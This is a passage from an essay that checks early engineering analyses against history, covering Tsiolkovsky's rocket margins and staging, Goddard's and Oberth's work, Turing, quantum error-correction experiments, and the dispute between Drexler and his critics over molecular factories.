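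Tsiolkovsky also calculated how much a rocket loses to gravity. If its thrust only equals its weight, it hangs in the air until the fuel runs out and then falls. If the thrust gives ten times the acceleration of gravity, a vertical climb loses only a tenth of the final speed. The passengers would then weigh ten times as much as usual for nearly two minutes, so he suggested immersing them in liquid. A slanting path wastes less energy. He put the loss at 3.4% of the work for a path about 14 degrees above the horizontal, compared with 10% for a vertical climb.

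Tsiolkovsky wrote in the paper that the problem needed "a thousand times more work than I have done". He did not know whether any combustion chamber could survive the heat, though he suggested cooling it with circulating liquid metal and lining it with carbon or tungsten. He argued that the tanks could be light, because liquids that are free to evaporate exert little pressure, but he gave no figure for their weight. He also repeated a report that iron becomes many times stronger at the temperature of liquid air. A German engineer corrected this in 1927, and Tsiolkovsky dropped the claim.

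The most important weakness in Tsiolkovsky's analysis was his figure for exhaust speed. He presented 5,700 metres per second as the most anyone could count on for the time being, and admitted that it was somewhat exaggerated. It is nearly 30% higher than good hydrogen engines achieve. Tsiolkovsky used an upper limit where Drexler's method calls for a cautious figure.

A rocket with the exhaust speed Tsiolkovsky assumed could reach 9.4 km/s with a mass ratio of 5.2. If tanks and engines made up 12% of its mass, a single stage could carry about 8% of its launch mass as cargo. With a realistic exhaust speed, it could carry no cargo. His design had too little margin for the error in his figures. He was still right that rockets could reach space, because a better design was possible, though he had not yet described it.

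### When he introduced staging

Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper describes a single vehicle that keeps its whole structure throughout the flight, but some accounts credit him with the better, multistage design from the start. SF Encyclopedia's *Tsiolkovsky, Konstantin* says he proposed multistage liquid-fuelled rockets in 1903, and the Fourmilab review says he had shown by 1903 that a multistage rocket could reach orbit.

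Staging appears in Tsiolkovsky's work in the 1920s. In a 1926 essay, reprinted in his *Works on Rocket Technology* (1947), he proposed that an "earth rocket" running along the ground should give a space rocket its initial speed. Starting at 3 km/s, with an exhaust speed of 5 km/s, the space rocket could reach 8 km/s with 1.8 times its own mass in propellant instead of four times.

In "Cosmic Rocket Trains" (1929) he worked out the full idea. The train was a line of identical rockets, each with an empty mass of nine tonnes and 27 tonnes of fuel. The front rocket fired first, pulling the others behind it, and then dropped away so that the next could fire. By this time he was also assuming more cautious exhaust speeds. At 3 km/s, a single rocket would reach only about 4.2 km/s, while the last rocket of a train of ten would reach about 9 km/s. He calculated that seven or eight rockets would be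 enough to reach orbital speed.

Others had thought of stages before Tsiolkovsky. Firework makers had stacked one rocket on another since at least the seventeenth century, and the American physicist Robert Goddard had patented a "primary and secondary" rocket before the First World War ended. The date of Tsiolkovsky's rocket train matters because the calculation for a single stage leaves so little margin. Misdating the rocket train to 1903 makes his first paper look like a complete case for reaching orbit, when he had not yet added the staging that makes the case robust.

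### Oberth's caution and Goddard's measurements

Hermann Oberth, a German-speaking student from Transylvania, came closer to Drexler's method in *Rockets in Planetary Space* (1923), some sixty years before Drexler named it. Oberth explained that he did not need to calculate exactly how high a rocket would go if he could show that it met the minimum requirement. Exhaust speed could vary by as much as 9% in some cases, so he treated it as constant at its least favourable value to get a lower bound.

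Goddard dealt with the same uncertainty by experiment. In *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes* (1919), he reported that ordinary powder rockets expelled gas at only about 1,000 feet per second and turned 2% of their energy into motion. He then fired smokeless powder in strong steel chambers with smooth, tapered nozzles, and measured almost 8,000 feet per second at about 64% efficiency. He also ran tests in a vacuum and found much the same speeds as in air. The New York Times still mocked him in 1920 for supposing that a rocket could work in a vacuum.

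Goddard's steel chambers were too heavy to fly if each held only one charge, so he proposed feeding many charges into a single chamber, like cartridges into a rapid-fire gun. He called this mechanism "self-evidently operative" and saw no need to test it. His measurements of exhaust speed stood up well, but he spent years trying to make the feed mechanism work before he gave up and turned to liquid fuel in 1921.

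### A proof that the Moon was out of reach

In 1941 J. W. Campbell, an astronomer at the University of Alberta, published "Rocket Flight to the Moon" in the *Philosophical Magazine*. He calculated that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off to carry one pound to the Moon and back. Arthur C. Clarke later discussed the paper in *Profiles of the Future* and found no fault with the mathematics. He put the true figure for rockets of the early 1960s at very roughly one ton per pound.

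Clarke traced the error to the flight plan. Campbell had chosen a path that wasted a great deal of energy and an acceleration so low that the rocket burned most of its fuel holding itself up against gravity. Tsiolkovsky's formula for a vertical climb shows the effect of low acceleration. Suppose gravity is constant and a rocket with an exhaust speed of 3 km/s has to reach Earth's escape speed of 11.2 km/s. If its thrust gives ten times the acceleration of gravity, it needs a mass ratio of about 63. The ratio rises to about 1,750 at twice the acceleration of gravity and about 73,000 at one and a half times.

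Campbell had ruled out only one way of flying to the Moon. Tsiolkovsky ran into a similar problem in 1903 when he considered landing. If a rocket used five times its empty mass in propellant to gain speed and then had to fire its engine to lose the same speed, it would need 35 times its empty mass in propellant. By 1924 he had proposed braking with the atmosphere instead, which removes the need for most of the extra propellant.

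Other sceptics doubted only the existing plans. After the war, Time quoted the British astronomer J. G. Porter, who thought engineers had overlooked some basic difficulties in getting to the Moon. He accepted that the general idea of space travel was "sound enough", so a better plan could answer his objection.

### Turing's machine

Muehlhauser and Hibbard cite computing as another precedent. They say Alan Turing described what mechanical computers could and could not do several years before anyone worked out how to build them.

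Turing's 1936 paper, "On Computable Numbers", answered a question in logic. He imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, following a finite list of rules. He showed that a single "universal" machine can imitate any other if its tape holds a description of the other machine's rules. He also proved that no such machine can decide in every case whether another machine will ever print a given symbol.

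These results apply to every programmable computer built since, but the paper fits Drexler's sense of exploratory engineering rather badly. Turing's machine has an unlimited supply of tape. He gave no materials, speeds or error rates, so nobody could tell from the paper whether a useful computer would run for an hour without breaking down. The builders of ENIAC, an American computer finished in 1945, worried seriously about this because any of its roughly 18,000 vacuum tubes might burn out. They dealt with the problem by choosing reliable tubes and running them well below their limits.

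The timing is also less clear-cut than Muehlhauser and Hibbard suggest. Konrad Zuse began building his first computer in Berlin in 1936, unaware of the paper Turing published that year. Charles Babbage is a better example of Drexler's method. In the 1830s he produced a physical design for a general-purpose computer, the Analytical Engine, about a century before anyone had a working one. The design used metal wheels and levers whose motion he could analyse.

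### Quantum error correction

Quantum computing was the only case on the 2014 list that involved machines nobody could yet build. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1, and for some problems it needs far fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary computer. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly. The obvious objection was that a long calculation might need billions of operations, and laboratory qubits were so fragile that they produced errors far too often.

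Shor and Andrew Steane replied in the mid-1990s with codes that spread the information of one "logical" qubit over several physical ones, so that a computer can detect and repair errors without reading the information. Theorists then proved the threshold theorem: adding physical qubits makes the logical qubit as reliable as desired if the error rate of each operation is below a certain threshold, but less reliable if the rate is above it.

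In the surface code, which arranges qubits in a square grid, the threshold is around 1%. The logical error rate falls roughly as

(*p*/*p*<sub>th</sub>)<sup>(*d*+1)/2</sup>

where *p* is the physical error rate, *p*<sub>th</sub> is the threshold, and *d*, the "distance", is the width of the grid. If *p* is half the threshold, the logical error rate halves each time the distance grows by two.

A team at Google found this pattern in an experiment that *Nature* published in February 2025. Each increase in distance, from 3 to 5 and from 5 to 7, cut the logical error rate by a factor of about 2.14. The largest grid used 101 physical qubits to hold one logical qubit, which kept its information 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip. A group led from Harvard reported a similar gain late in 2025, using a machine with up to 448 single-atom qubits.

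So the theory has passed an experimental test, though at a modest scale. The Google team's logical qubit still failed about once in 700 cycles. The team estimated that, at the same rate of improvement, reaching one error in a million cycles would take a distance-27 code with 1,457 physical qubits. Useful calculations need many such logical qubits. In May 2025 Craig Gidney, also at Google, estimated that a machine with just under a million physical qubits could break RSA-2048, a common type of encryption key, in less than a week.

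The theorem also rests on the assumption that errors occur more or less independently, or at least not in large coordinated groups. Some sceptics, notably the mathematician Gil Kalai, have argued that real errors will not meet this condition. When the Google team ran a simpler code for a long time, they found rare bursts, roughly one an hour, that disturbed many qubits at once. Engineers may well be able to suppress these bursts, but an analysis on paper can miss this kind of failure, and the bursts appeared only after the machine was built.

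### The designs that people forget

Apart from Leonardo's wings, most of these examples are of people who turned out to be right, so they are a biased test of the method. Historians start from a working rocket and look for who thought of it first, so they miss proposals for rockets that were never built.

The Soviet historian Victor Sokolsky asked how many early proposals for rocket flight anyone had carried out. He counted about thirty designs for reaction-driven flying machines in the nineteenth century alone, and thought the idea had attracted inventors because it seemed simple. These inventors are much less well known today than Tsiolkovsky.

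Quoting only Tsiolkovsky's successes would overstate his foresight, because his papers also contain many forgotten designs. He expected spacecraft to develop gradually from aeroplanes. The first rocket of his 1929 train was to run along a track for almost 290 km before separating, with each rocket firing small charges through perhaps 40 tubes. In the last year of his life he preferred a fleet of rocket planes that would pump fuel into one another in flight. None of these became the way to reach orbit. His liquid-fuelled rocket of 1903 was a much better prediction. It had pumps, automatic control and rudders in the exhaust, and German engineers used all of these in the V-2 missile, which first flew successfully in 1942.

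Smithsonian magazine's *H.M.S. Moon Rocket* recounts that the British Interplanetary Society was working on a Moon rocket in the summer of 1939. The design was careful in many respects. Gizmodo's *The Union Jack on the Moon* describes its ceramic nose, fitted couches and optical devices that would give the crew a steady view of the sky from a rotating cabin. The society planned to lift the rocket with about 2,500 solid-fuel motors, but nobody built it. The rockets that carried astronauts to the Moon thirty years later used a few large liquid-fuelled engines to lift off.

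A design that nobody builds may still be sound. Babbage finished the plans for a calculating machine, Difference Engine No. 2, in 1849 but could not get the money to build it. The Science Museum in London completed the calculating section in 1991, making the parts no more precisely than he could have, and it worked. It is still unknown whether Project Orion, an American plan from the late 1950s to drive a spaceship by exploding nuclear bombs behind it, would have worked. Its engineers flew a small model using chemical explosives, but a 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space, and the project ended two years later.

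VentureStar is a more damaging case because its designers had modern physics and computers. In the 1990s Lockheed Martin and NASA planned it as a hydrogen-fuelled vehicle that would reach orbit in one stage. As the table above shows, the rocket equation permits this only if the structure is extremely light. In 1999 a lightweight hydrogen tank for the half-size test vehicle failed structurally in a ground test, and NASA stopped funding the programme in 2001. No law of physics ruled out the vehicle, but the design had very little margin, and one component used it up.

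Nobody can work out a success rate from these cases, because nobody kept a list of designs and recorded beforehand which ones should work. Each of the failures did break one of Drexler's conditions. Leonardo had no theory of wings, Goddard took an untested mechanism for granted, and VentureStar's engineers had almost no room for error. This pattern is encouraging for Drexler's method, but a broken condition is easy to find once a design has failed, and Tsiolkovsky's first rocket broke one too.

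### Did the analysis lead to the machines?

Muehlhauser and Hibbard's claim that early analyses of spaceflight "enabled" people to build and launch the first spacecraft is hard to defend for Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper outside Russia. The NASA historians who reprinted Tsiolkovsky in English judged that the paper had minimal effect on rocket research worldwide because nobody translated it until much later. Mikhail Tikhonravov, who introduced the 1947 edition of Tsiolkovsky, estimated that only about 7,500 copies of Tsiolkovsky's rocket works were printed in thirty years.

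Tsiolkovsky had more influence inside the Soviet Union. Tikhonravov knew Tsiolkovsky's papers before he built anything, and went on to design one of the country's first liquid-fuelled rockets and later work on Sputnik. Sergei Korolev, who led the early Soviet space programme, wrote an essay on Tsiolkovsky's engineering proposals that opens Tsiolkovsky's *Selected Works* (2006). Admiration after the fact is weak evidence of influence, though, and the Soviet state had its own reasons to promote a Russian pioneer.

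Oberth's book sat in libraries "mostly unread" in the summer of 1923, according to a 1946 article at Airplanes and Rockets. One of its readers was Wernher von Braun, who went on to direct the development of the V-2 and later the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. Goddard's calculations had a more direct result. He sent them to the Smithsonian Institution with his measurements in 1916, and it gave him $5,000 to continue. In March 1926 he launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket, which rose 41 feet, according to Scientific American's editorial note to Goddard's *That Moon Rocket Proposition* (1921).

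The early analysis of spaceflight mattered because it persuaded a few capable people that the field was worth a career when most others thought it absurd. No single analysis was indispensable, since Tsiolkovsky, Goddard and Oberth each derived the rocket equation independently and the British mathematician William Moore had outlined it around 1810. Funding came from military demand rather than from the analysis. The German army paid for the V-2 because it wanted a weapon, and the rockets that launched the first satellites grew out of missile programmes.

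Turing's influence on the first computers is more disputed. John von Neumann, whose 1945 report set out the design most later computers followed, knew Turing's work and recommended it to colleagues, but did not cite it in the report. The engineers J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly had reached the idea of storing programs in memory through practical work on ENIAC. Turing was an engineer as well as a theorist, and designed a computer himself in 1945.

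The link is much clearer in quantum computing. Experimenters run error-correcting codes that theorists devised, and they judge their qubits against the error threshold that theorists calculated. Without that theory, nobody would have had a good reason to use 101 error-prone qubits to store one logical qubit.

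## Molecular nanotechnology: Drexler's calculations and the dispute over them

Experimenters have begun to test the theory of quantum error correction on real machines, but nobody can yet test the molecular factories in Drexler's *Nanosystems* this way. People have argued about the factories for more than thirty years using his calculations, a few experiments on single atoms, and what chemists know about how molecules behave.

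### What the factory would do

In chapters 13 and 14 of *Nanosystems*, Drexler describes how his factory would handle material in stages. Receptors, pockets shaped to hold one kind of molecule, would pick the wanted molecules out of a liquid. Belts and rollers would carry them and press them together, so that each station repeated a single reaction on a stream of identical parts. For more varied work, programmable arms about 100 nanometres long would place reactive molecules wherever the design called for them. (A nanometre, or nm, is ten angstroms, the width of a few atoms.) Drexler calls this kind of chemistry mechanosynthesis, because a mechanical device controls where the molecules react. Larger machines would then join the small pieces into blocks, and the blocks into products big enough to hold.

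The factory replaced the "replicating assemblers" of Drexler's 1986 book, which were tiny free-standing machines that would build things, including copies of themselves. Drexler (2006) wrote in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, an expanded edition of that book, that further study had shown this approach to be needlessly complex and inefficient. Several critics went on attacking the older design.

Drexler listed the claimed capabilities in his first chapter, and Open Philanthropy reprinted the list. It includes:

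| Capability | Claimed figure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in placing molecules | about 0.1 nm |
| Speed of mechanosynthesis | over 10<sup>6</sup> operations per second for each device |
| Time to assemble a 1 kg object | under 10<sup>4</sup> seconds, or less than three hours |
| Time for a production system to double the stock of equipment | under 10<sup>4</sup> seconds |
| Computing | 10<sup>16</sup> instructions per second for each watt |
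| Strength of large components | over 5 × 10<sup>10</sup> pascals, more than 30 times that of bridge cable steel |

A rough check shows how the figures fit together. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> atoms. A device that places a million atoms a second, one at a time, places 10<sup>10</sup> atoms in 10<sup>4</sup> seconds, so the factory would need about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> devices. If each took up a cube 100 nm across, together they would fill only about a teaspoon.

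The speed comes from the small size. At the same tip speed, an arm a ten-millionth as long makes ten million times as many strokes per second. In a 1995 paper, Drexler compared a 100 kg robot arm one metre long with the same mass of machinery divided into 10<sup>21</sup> arms, each a ten-millionth of a metre long. At full speed, the small arms would process 10,000 tonnes a second and lose 100 million watts to friction. Slowing them a thousandfold would cut the output to 10 tonnes a second and the friction loss to 100 watts, because the power lost to this kind of drag rises with the square of the speed.

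Drexler pointed out that these arrays were not complete factories, which would also need transport, power, cooling and control. He claimed only that a complete 10 kg factory would make 10 kg of products in "hours or less". Even at one hour, that is more than 300,000 times slower per kilogram of machinery than the slowed-down arms. The claim about speed therefore has a generous margin, but that doesn't help if the molecules react in the wrong way.

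### Easy to model, hard to make

Drexler chose stiff structures that are easy to model. He calls them "diamondoid", meaning that, like diamond, they are solids held together by a dense three-dimensional network of strong bonds. In the 1995 paper he explained why ordinary manufacturing is much harder to analyse. The yield of a chemical reaction, or the form in which a material solidifies, can depend on energy differences of around 10<sup>-21</sup> joules per molecule, about a quarter of *kT*, the unit of thermal energy, at room temperature. Chemists' computer models often could not predict differences that small. In a molecular factory, a machine would control where each reaction happens by positioning the molecules, so small errors in the calculated energies should matter less.

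Nobody knew how to make the structures. Drexler estimated that a cubic nanometre could hold more than 10<sup>148</sup> diamondoid arrangements of atoms, and he admitted that chemists had never made a specified irregular arrangement of nearly 100 atoms. Ordinary synthesis loses material at every step. Chemists consider a 90% yield high, but 200 steps at that yield would turn a tonne of starting material into less than a milligram of product.

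A mechanical arm that put each molecule in the right place could avoid these losses. But the arm in Drexler's design is a diamondoid structure, so a different kind of machine would have to build the first one. Drexler chose to study what he could model, which made his analysis of the factory more reliable but also lengthened the route to building it.

### How far a molecular arm shakes

Heat makes everything at this scale tremble, so an arm that aims at one atom may hit its neighbour. For an arm held in place by a springy structure, the typical displacement is

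*σ* = √(*kT*/*k*<sub>s</sub>)

where *k*<sub>s</sub> is the stiffness, the force needed to push the tip a given distance to one side. At 300 K, which is a warm room, *kT* is 4.1 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules. An arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre (N/m) therefore has

*σ* = √(4.1 × 10<sup>-21</sup> / 10) ≈ 2 × 10<sup>-11</sup> m, or 0.02 nm

Neighbouring sites on the diamond surface that Drexler considered are 0.25 nm apart, about twelve times this distance. Displacements follow a bell curve, so the chance of finding the tip at distance *d* from its target, compared with the chance of finding it on target, is e<sup>−*d*²/2*σ*²</sup>. The result depends very strongly on stiffness:

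| Stiffness | Typical displacement | Relative chance at the next site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 N/m | 0.064 nm | 1 in 2,000 |
| 5 N/m | 0.029 nm | about 4 × 10<sup>-17</sup> |
| 10 N/m | 0.020 nm | about 2 × 10<sup>-33</sup> |

Drexler wanted fewer than one such error in 10<sup>15</sup> operations, and a stiffness of 5 N/m is enough for that. A single carbon–carbon bond has a bending stiffness of about 30 N/m, and a cubic nanometre of diamond has a shear stiffness of about 500 N/m, so 10 N/m is a plausible target for an arm. But a long arm is less stiff than its parts, and a machine whose arm reached only 1 N/m would be useless.

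An error rate of 10<sup>-15</sup> would still leave about 50 billion misplaced atoms in a kilogram of carbon. A product can still work despite these errors if its designers include spare parts, as Drexler did. The factory's own arms are small enough that almost none would be affected. The arm design in *Nanosystems* has about four million atoms, so only one arm in 250 million would contain a misplaced atom.

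This calculation covers only molecules that react at the wrong site. It assumes that a molecule at the right site will react as the designer intended, and most of the later dispute was about that assumption.

### How long a part stays in place

Once a part is in position, random jolts may still knock it out, even over the barriers of about 50 *kT* that Drexler asked for. Atoms vibrate around 10<sup>13</sup> times a second, and each vibration is in effect an attempt to cross the barrier. The rate of unwanted changes at one site is therefore about

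10<sup>13</sup> × e<sup>−50</sup> ≈ 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup> per second

or once in about 16 years. For a single part that is excellent. A machine with a million such sites, though, would suffer an unwanted change somewhere in less than nine minutes.

To restore the rate of one change in 16 years, the designer has to raise every barrier by *kT* ln(10<sup>6</sup>), or about 14 *kT*, to 64 *kT*. A system with 10<sup>25</sup> sites would need about 108 *kT*. The required barrier grows slowly with the size of the system, and strong materials can supply it, since breaking a typical carbon–carbon bond takes about 140 *kT*.

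Diamondoid parts should therefore last if breaking a strong bond is the easiest way for them to fail. That may not be true on a half-finished surface, where an atom that has only some of its usual bonds can slide to a new position over a much lower energy barrier. A factory that builds things atom by atom is always working on such surfaces.

### What experimenters have done

In 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer, physicists at IBM, spelled out the company's name in 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface. They used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which senses a surface by passing a fine metal needle over it and measuring a tiny electric current. Drexler called this the first clear laboratory demonstration of the principle behind his factory, though he granted that the method could not make stable structures of practical interest. Xenon hardly bonds to anything, and the atoms stayed in place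 only because the experimenters kept the surface at about 4 degrees above absolute zero.

In 2003, a group at Osaka University came much closer to mechanosynthesis using an atomic force microscope, which senses a surface by the forces on its tip. At 78 K, in an ultra-high vacuum, they pressed the tip gently against a silicon surface, pulled out a single atom they had selected, and put a silicon atom back into a gap. They broke and made the strong bonds between silicon atoms by mechanical force.

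Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, argues that this experiment showed Drexler's version of mechanosynthesis to be possible. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham whose group moves single molecules with probe microscopes, disagreed. After the Osaka result appeared, he wrote on Richard Jones's blog, Soft Machines, that nobody had yet demonstrated even one mechanosynthetic step as *Nanosystems* describes it.

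They were using the word "mechanosynthesis" differently. In the broad sense, it means any reaction driven by mechanical positioning, and the Osaka group did that. Drexler's proposal needs a tool of known structure that can repeatedly pick up a chosen group of atoms and add it to a diamondoid surface. The silicon experiment is good evidence that mechanical force can control a strong bond at a chosen site, but much weaker evidence on whether a useful set of such tools exists.

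Progress towards that set has been slow. In 2008 Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle published a theoretical study of nine molecular tools that they calculated could build diamond and more of the same tools. Rintamaki found no published experiment that directly followed it up. He also considers two theoretical papers, from 2021 and 2023, on lifting and placing single atoms, and doubts that either method would work well for building in three dimensions. Experimenters have gone further with flat patterns. In 2016 a group in Delft stored a kilobyte of data by sliding individual chlorine atoms across a copper surface, and used part of it to store a passage from Feynman's talk.

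Rintamaki sets out five milestones: any mechanosynthesis, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler, and an object large enough to see. He counts only the first as complete. As of late 2026, no laboratory is known to have made a motor or assembler by mechanosynthesis.

The softer route, through proteins and DNA, has gone better. In the 1981 paper that began his work on the subject, Drexler argued that engineers could design new proteins before scientists could predict how natural ones fold. A protein of 1,000 amino acids has about 10<sup>1300</sup> possible sequences, so even if only a tiny fraction fold predictably, an engineer has plenty to choose from. He was right. In 2003 David Baker's group at the University of Washington made a protein with a shape unknown in nature that folded almost exactly as designed. Scientists couldn't reliably predict how natural proteins fold until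 the AI system AlphaFold in 2020. Researchers can now also design DNA strands that fold into structures of a million atoms or more.

This evidence covers only parts and single operations. A factory would need machines that supply and repair one another and carry out millions of operations a second, almost all of them successfully. No experiment has come near that, so the case for the whole system still rests on calculation.

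### Smalley's fingers

Drexler's best-known opponent was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. Smalley explained his two objections in a 1997 interview with David Pescovitz, in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. The first was that a robot that picks up atoms needs fingers smaller than the atoms, but its fingers would be too fat because they are made of atoms too. The second was that the fingers would be too sticky, because an atom that bonds to a finger may not come off.

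Smalley's underlying objection was that the machine would have to control too many motions at once. He estimated that up to 20 atoms take part in a typical reaction and that each can move in three directions, which makes up to 60 separate motions. But he told Pescovitz that a finger with a catalyst or an enzyme (a protein that speeds up and steers reactions in living cells) on its end could probably do the job. Four years later, he took a harder position in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001), where he asked how soon anyone would see robots of the kind Drexler imagined and answered "never".

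If Smalley was right, physical law rules out Drexler's machines. Drexler replied in an open letter in April 2003 that neither he nor anyone else had proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules. The atoms inside a molecule are already bonded to one another, so nothing else needs to hold them. The stickiness that worried Smalley is useful, because a tool releases its load if the load bonds more strongly to the workpiece than to the tool. Ribosomes also build proteins to atomic precision without such fingers.

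This is a good answer to the fingers objection, and Smalley more or less accepted it. In their exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News* that December, which Drexler reprinted in 2006, Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry. But he argued that enzymes work in water, so a machine that relied on them could not make silicon, steel, copper or anything else that living things cannot make. A machine that worked without water, he said, would need a kind of chemistry that had eluded chemists for centuries.

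The first half of this was too strong, since many enzymes work in other liquids, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil pointed out in a commentary that Drexler also reprinted. In any case, Drexler had not proposed to use enzymes in the finished factory. He answered that conveyors and arms would bring the molecules together, and that holding them in the right position would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Chemical groups fixed next to the reaction site could serve some of the functions of water or a catalyst in ordinary chemistry.

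Smalley's best argument came in his last letter. He agreed that a robot arm could make two molecules react, but said that it would usually be the wrong reaction. Nothing in Drexler's writings had convinced him that the list of reactions that would work reliably was anything but "a very, very short list". Smalley was questioning whether the designer knows enough about the reactions to be confident in them, not claiming that physical law forbids the factory. Under Drexler's own stricter rule, the designer has to show that this confidence is justified.

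Drexler could cite calculations in *Nanosystems* and in later work by Merkle and others, but no experiments with the tools themselves. Smalley then weakened his argument by treating the lack of a working strategy as a sign that Drexler privately agreed the idea was impossible. An incomplete plan is a reason to withhold belief in an idea, but not evidence that it cannot work.

### Surfaces, black boxes and untested steps

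Jones and Moriarty criticised *Nanosystems* after reading it closely, whereas Smalley's letters give little sign that he had read it closely. Jones and Moriarty found no obvious mistake in the physics. Jones thought Drexler had used the best methods of the time and made plausible estimates, but many vital components were still "black boxes", parts with a stated function but no worked-out mechanism. This is an objection to the premise that the parts would work together as a system, because nobody can check how a part affects its neighbours until somebody has designed it.

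Jones also thought that supporters of the idea underestimated thermal motion and the strong forces between surfaces at this scale, especially for machines that had to work in ordinary surroundings. Rintamaki replies that *Nanosystems* already deals rigorously with positional uncertainty. The calculation above supports him in the case of a stiff arm in the clean, sealed interior that Drexler specified, but not in the case of a machine that has to work in air or water, where stray molecules can stick to its parts.

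Moriarty concentrated on the smallest steps. In Jones's example, from Soft Machines' *Quotations for the week*, the machine strips the protective atom from one point on a surface, collects a building block, carries it to that point, bonds it there, and if necessary covers the new surface with another protective atom. Everything else in the factory depends on repeating sequences like this one.

Building atom by atom is difficult because most surfaces shift while a machine works on them. Atoms inside a crystal have neighbours on all sides, but cutting the crystal leaves the surface atoms with unused bonds. In many materials, these atoms then move into a new pattern that uses up the bonds, which physicists call reconstruction. Adding one atom may set off a rearrangement that moves the spot where the machine has to place the next one.

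Hydrogen-coated diamond is one of the few surfaces that largely avoids the problem, because the hydrogen uses up the spare bonds. Moriarty praised Drexler for choosing it, and thought that hydrogen-coated diamond or silicon might support a limited number of mechanosynthetic steps. But a suitable material needs almost no unused bonds, strong bonds in fixed directions, and high energy barriers that stop atoms from moving around, and he thought very few materials would meet all these conditions.

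How much this weakens Drexler's case depends on which claim he has to defend. In a passage of *Engines of Creation* headed "Universal Assemblers", he wrote that assemblers would let people build almost anything the laws of nature allow. When Moriarty criticised that idea, Drexler called it a distortion of what he had proposed, and Moriarty rightly answered by quoting the passage. However, the factory in *Nanosystems* needs only a small range of materials, and Open Philanthropy was unsure whether the two men disagreed about that. In an interview quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, Moriarty said that Drexler had made a "careful and clever choice" of system, and that he objected to extending it to every other material.

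A more specific dispute began in the mid-2000s, when Freitas proposed a way to make the first diamond-building tool. Its working end was a small molecule, and a diamond crystal would grow on the back of it as a handle. Moriarty doubted that the crystal would grow in the upside-down pyramid shape the proposal required, and Jones, in Soft Machines' *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, thought he was probably right. Phoenix pointed out that Freitas had a second method, in which a broken microscope tip would bond to the molecule directly. But Freitas had called the resulting tool inferior, because nobody could control how many molecules attached to the tip or at what angle.

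Moriarty's criticism here is about how to build a diamond factory, and does not show that a finished one would fail. Freitas and Merkle (2008), in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, took a similar view of a later article by Jones, and called several of the difficulties he raised "research challenges, not showstoppers". That is fair, but a research challenge can still take a century to solve.

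Drexler often answered doubts about a particular reaction by saying that another would do instead, and this frustrated Moriarty most. Engineers often make such substitutions, and Drexler's argument about having several possible answers supports them, but the factory needs a complete set of reactions that can make all its own parts. Suppose it needs ten reactions, with three independent candidates for each, and every candidate has a 60% chance of working. The chance that at least one candidate works is about 94% for each reaction, but only 0.94<sup>10</sup>, or a little over half, for all ten. The chance is lower if the candidates share a weakness, such as a surface that rearranges itself.

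Phoenix, a programmer by training, thought that designers could leave the choice of reaction until later, much as programmers write software without thinking about transistors. Jones accepted that this might prove possible for some parts of the system, but in his commentary on the debate at Soft Machines he objected to assuming it from the start. The reactions that work determine which surfaces and shapes a machine can make, and so which larger designs are possible. He also pointed out that hardware and software can't be separated as cleanly in living cells as in a computer.

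### The National Academies review

In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies examined whether the factory was feasible, as part of a wider review of federal nanotechnology research requested by Congress. According to Open Philanthropy, the committee gave the question four pages and came to no conclusion. It identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations, but wrote that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency that such systems could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended that the government fund experiments to connect the theory with the laboratory.

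Drexler had waited twenty years for an informed judgment by a competent committee, and he welcomed the review as one. He had some reason to be satisfied, since many people had believed that Smalley had disproved the idea. But the committee did not endorse it, and would not rely on calculations of error rates and speeds like Drexler's. In the terms of his own argument, the committee doubted that anybody knew how large the errors in the models could be.

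The committee's conclusion can be read as compatible with Drexler's claim. It said that nobody could predict what such factories might eventually achieve, and he had claimed only a lower bound, which can be sound even when the final limit is unknown. But the bound would still depend on the reactions working, which nobody had tested. The committee also noted that Drexler's questions fell outside both normal science, which seeks new knowledge, and normal engineering, which designs things that people can build fairly soon. This made his work hard to evaluate by the standards of either.

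The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, had been more dismissive in 2004, reporting that it found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy gave this finding less weight for two reasons. The report's few pages on the subject cited little beyond the exchange with Smalley, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of the chemist George Whitesides, and they seemed to be about the older assemblers rather than the factory.

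### Did this work lead to the National Nanotechnology Initiative?

Muehlhauser and Hibbard wrote in 2014 that exploratory engineering of this kind, which produces only designs on paper, "led to" large investments in nanoscale technology and to the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates the US government's research in the field. President Clinton announced the initiative at Caltech in January 2000.

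Drexler gave a very different account in 2006, writing that the initiative's founders had taken care not to invite a single speaker, spend "one dime" or put a word on their website that might suggest molecular manufacturing was worth considering. He had an obvious grievance, but others support his main point. The historian McCray, in *California Dreamin'*, found that the planners largely ignored both Drexler's ideas and his part in making the subject popular. After the initiative had begun, Drexler was still urging the government to make molecular machines a central priority of it, in *Dear Mr. President*, an open letter on the website Edge. Open Philanthropy noted that the 2015 federal budget gave the initiative more than $1.5 billion, but that nobody was running a focused programme to develop atomically precise manufacturing.

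Moriarty also denied that Drexler had inspired the science. The inventors of the scanning tunnelling microscope published their early results years before *Engines of Creation*, and Eigler and Schweizer did not cite Drexler when they reported moving xenon atoms. Feynman's calculation is unlikely to have inspired the science either, since McCray says that Feynman's talk faded into obscurity until interest in nanotechnology revived it two decades later.

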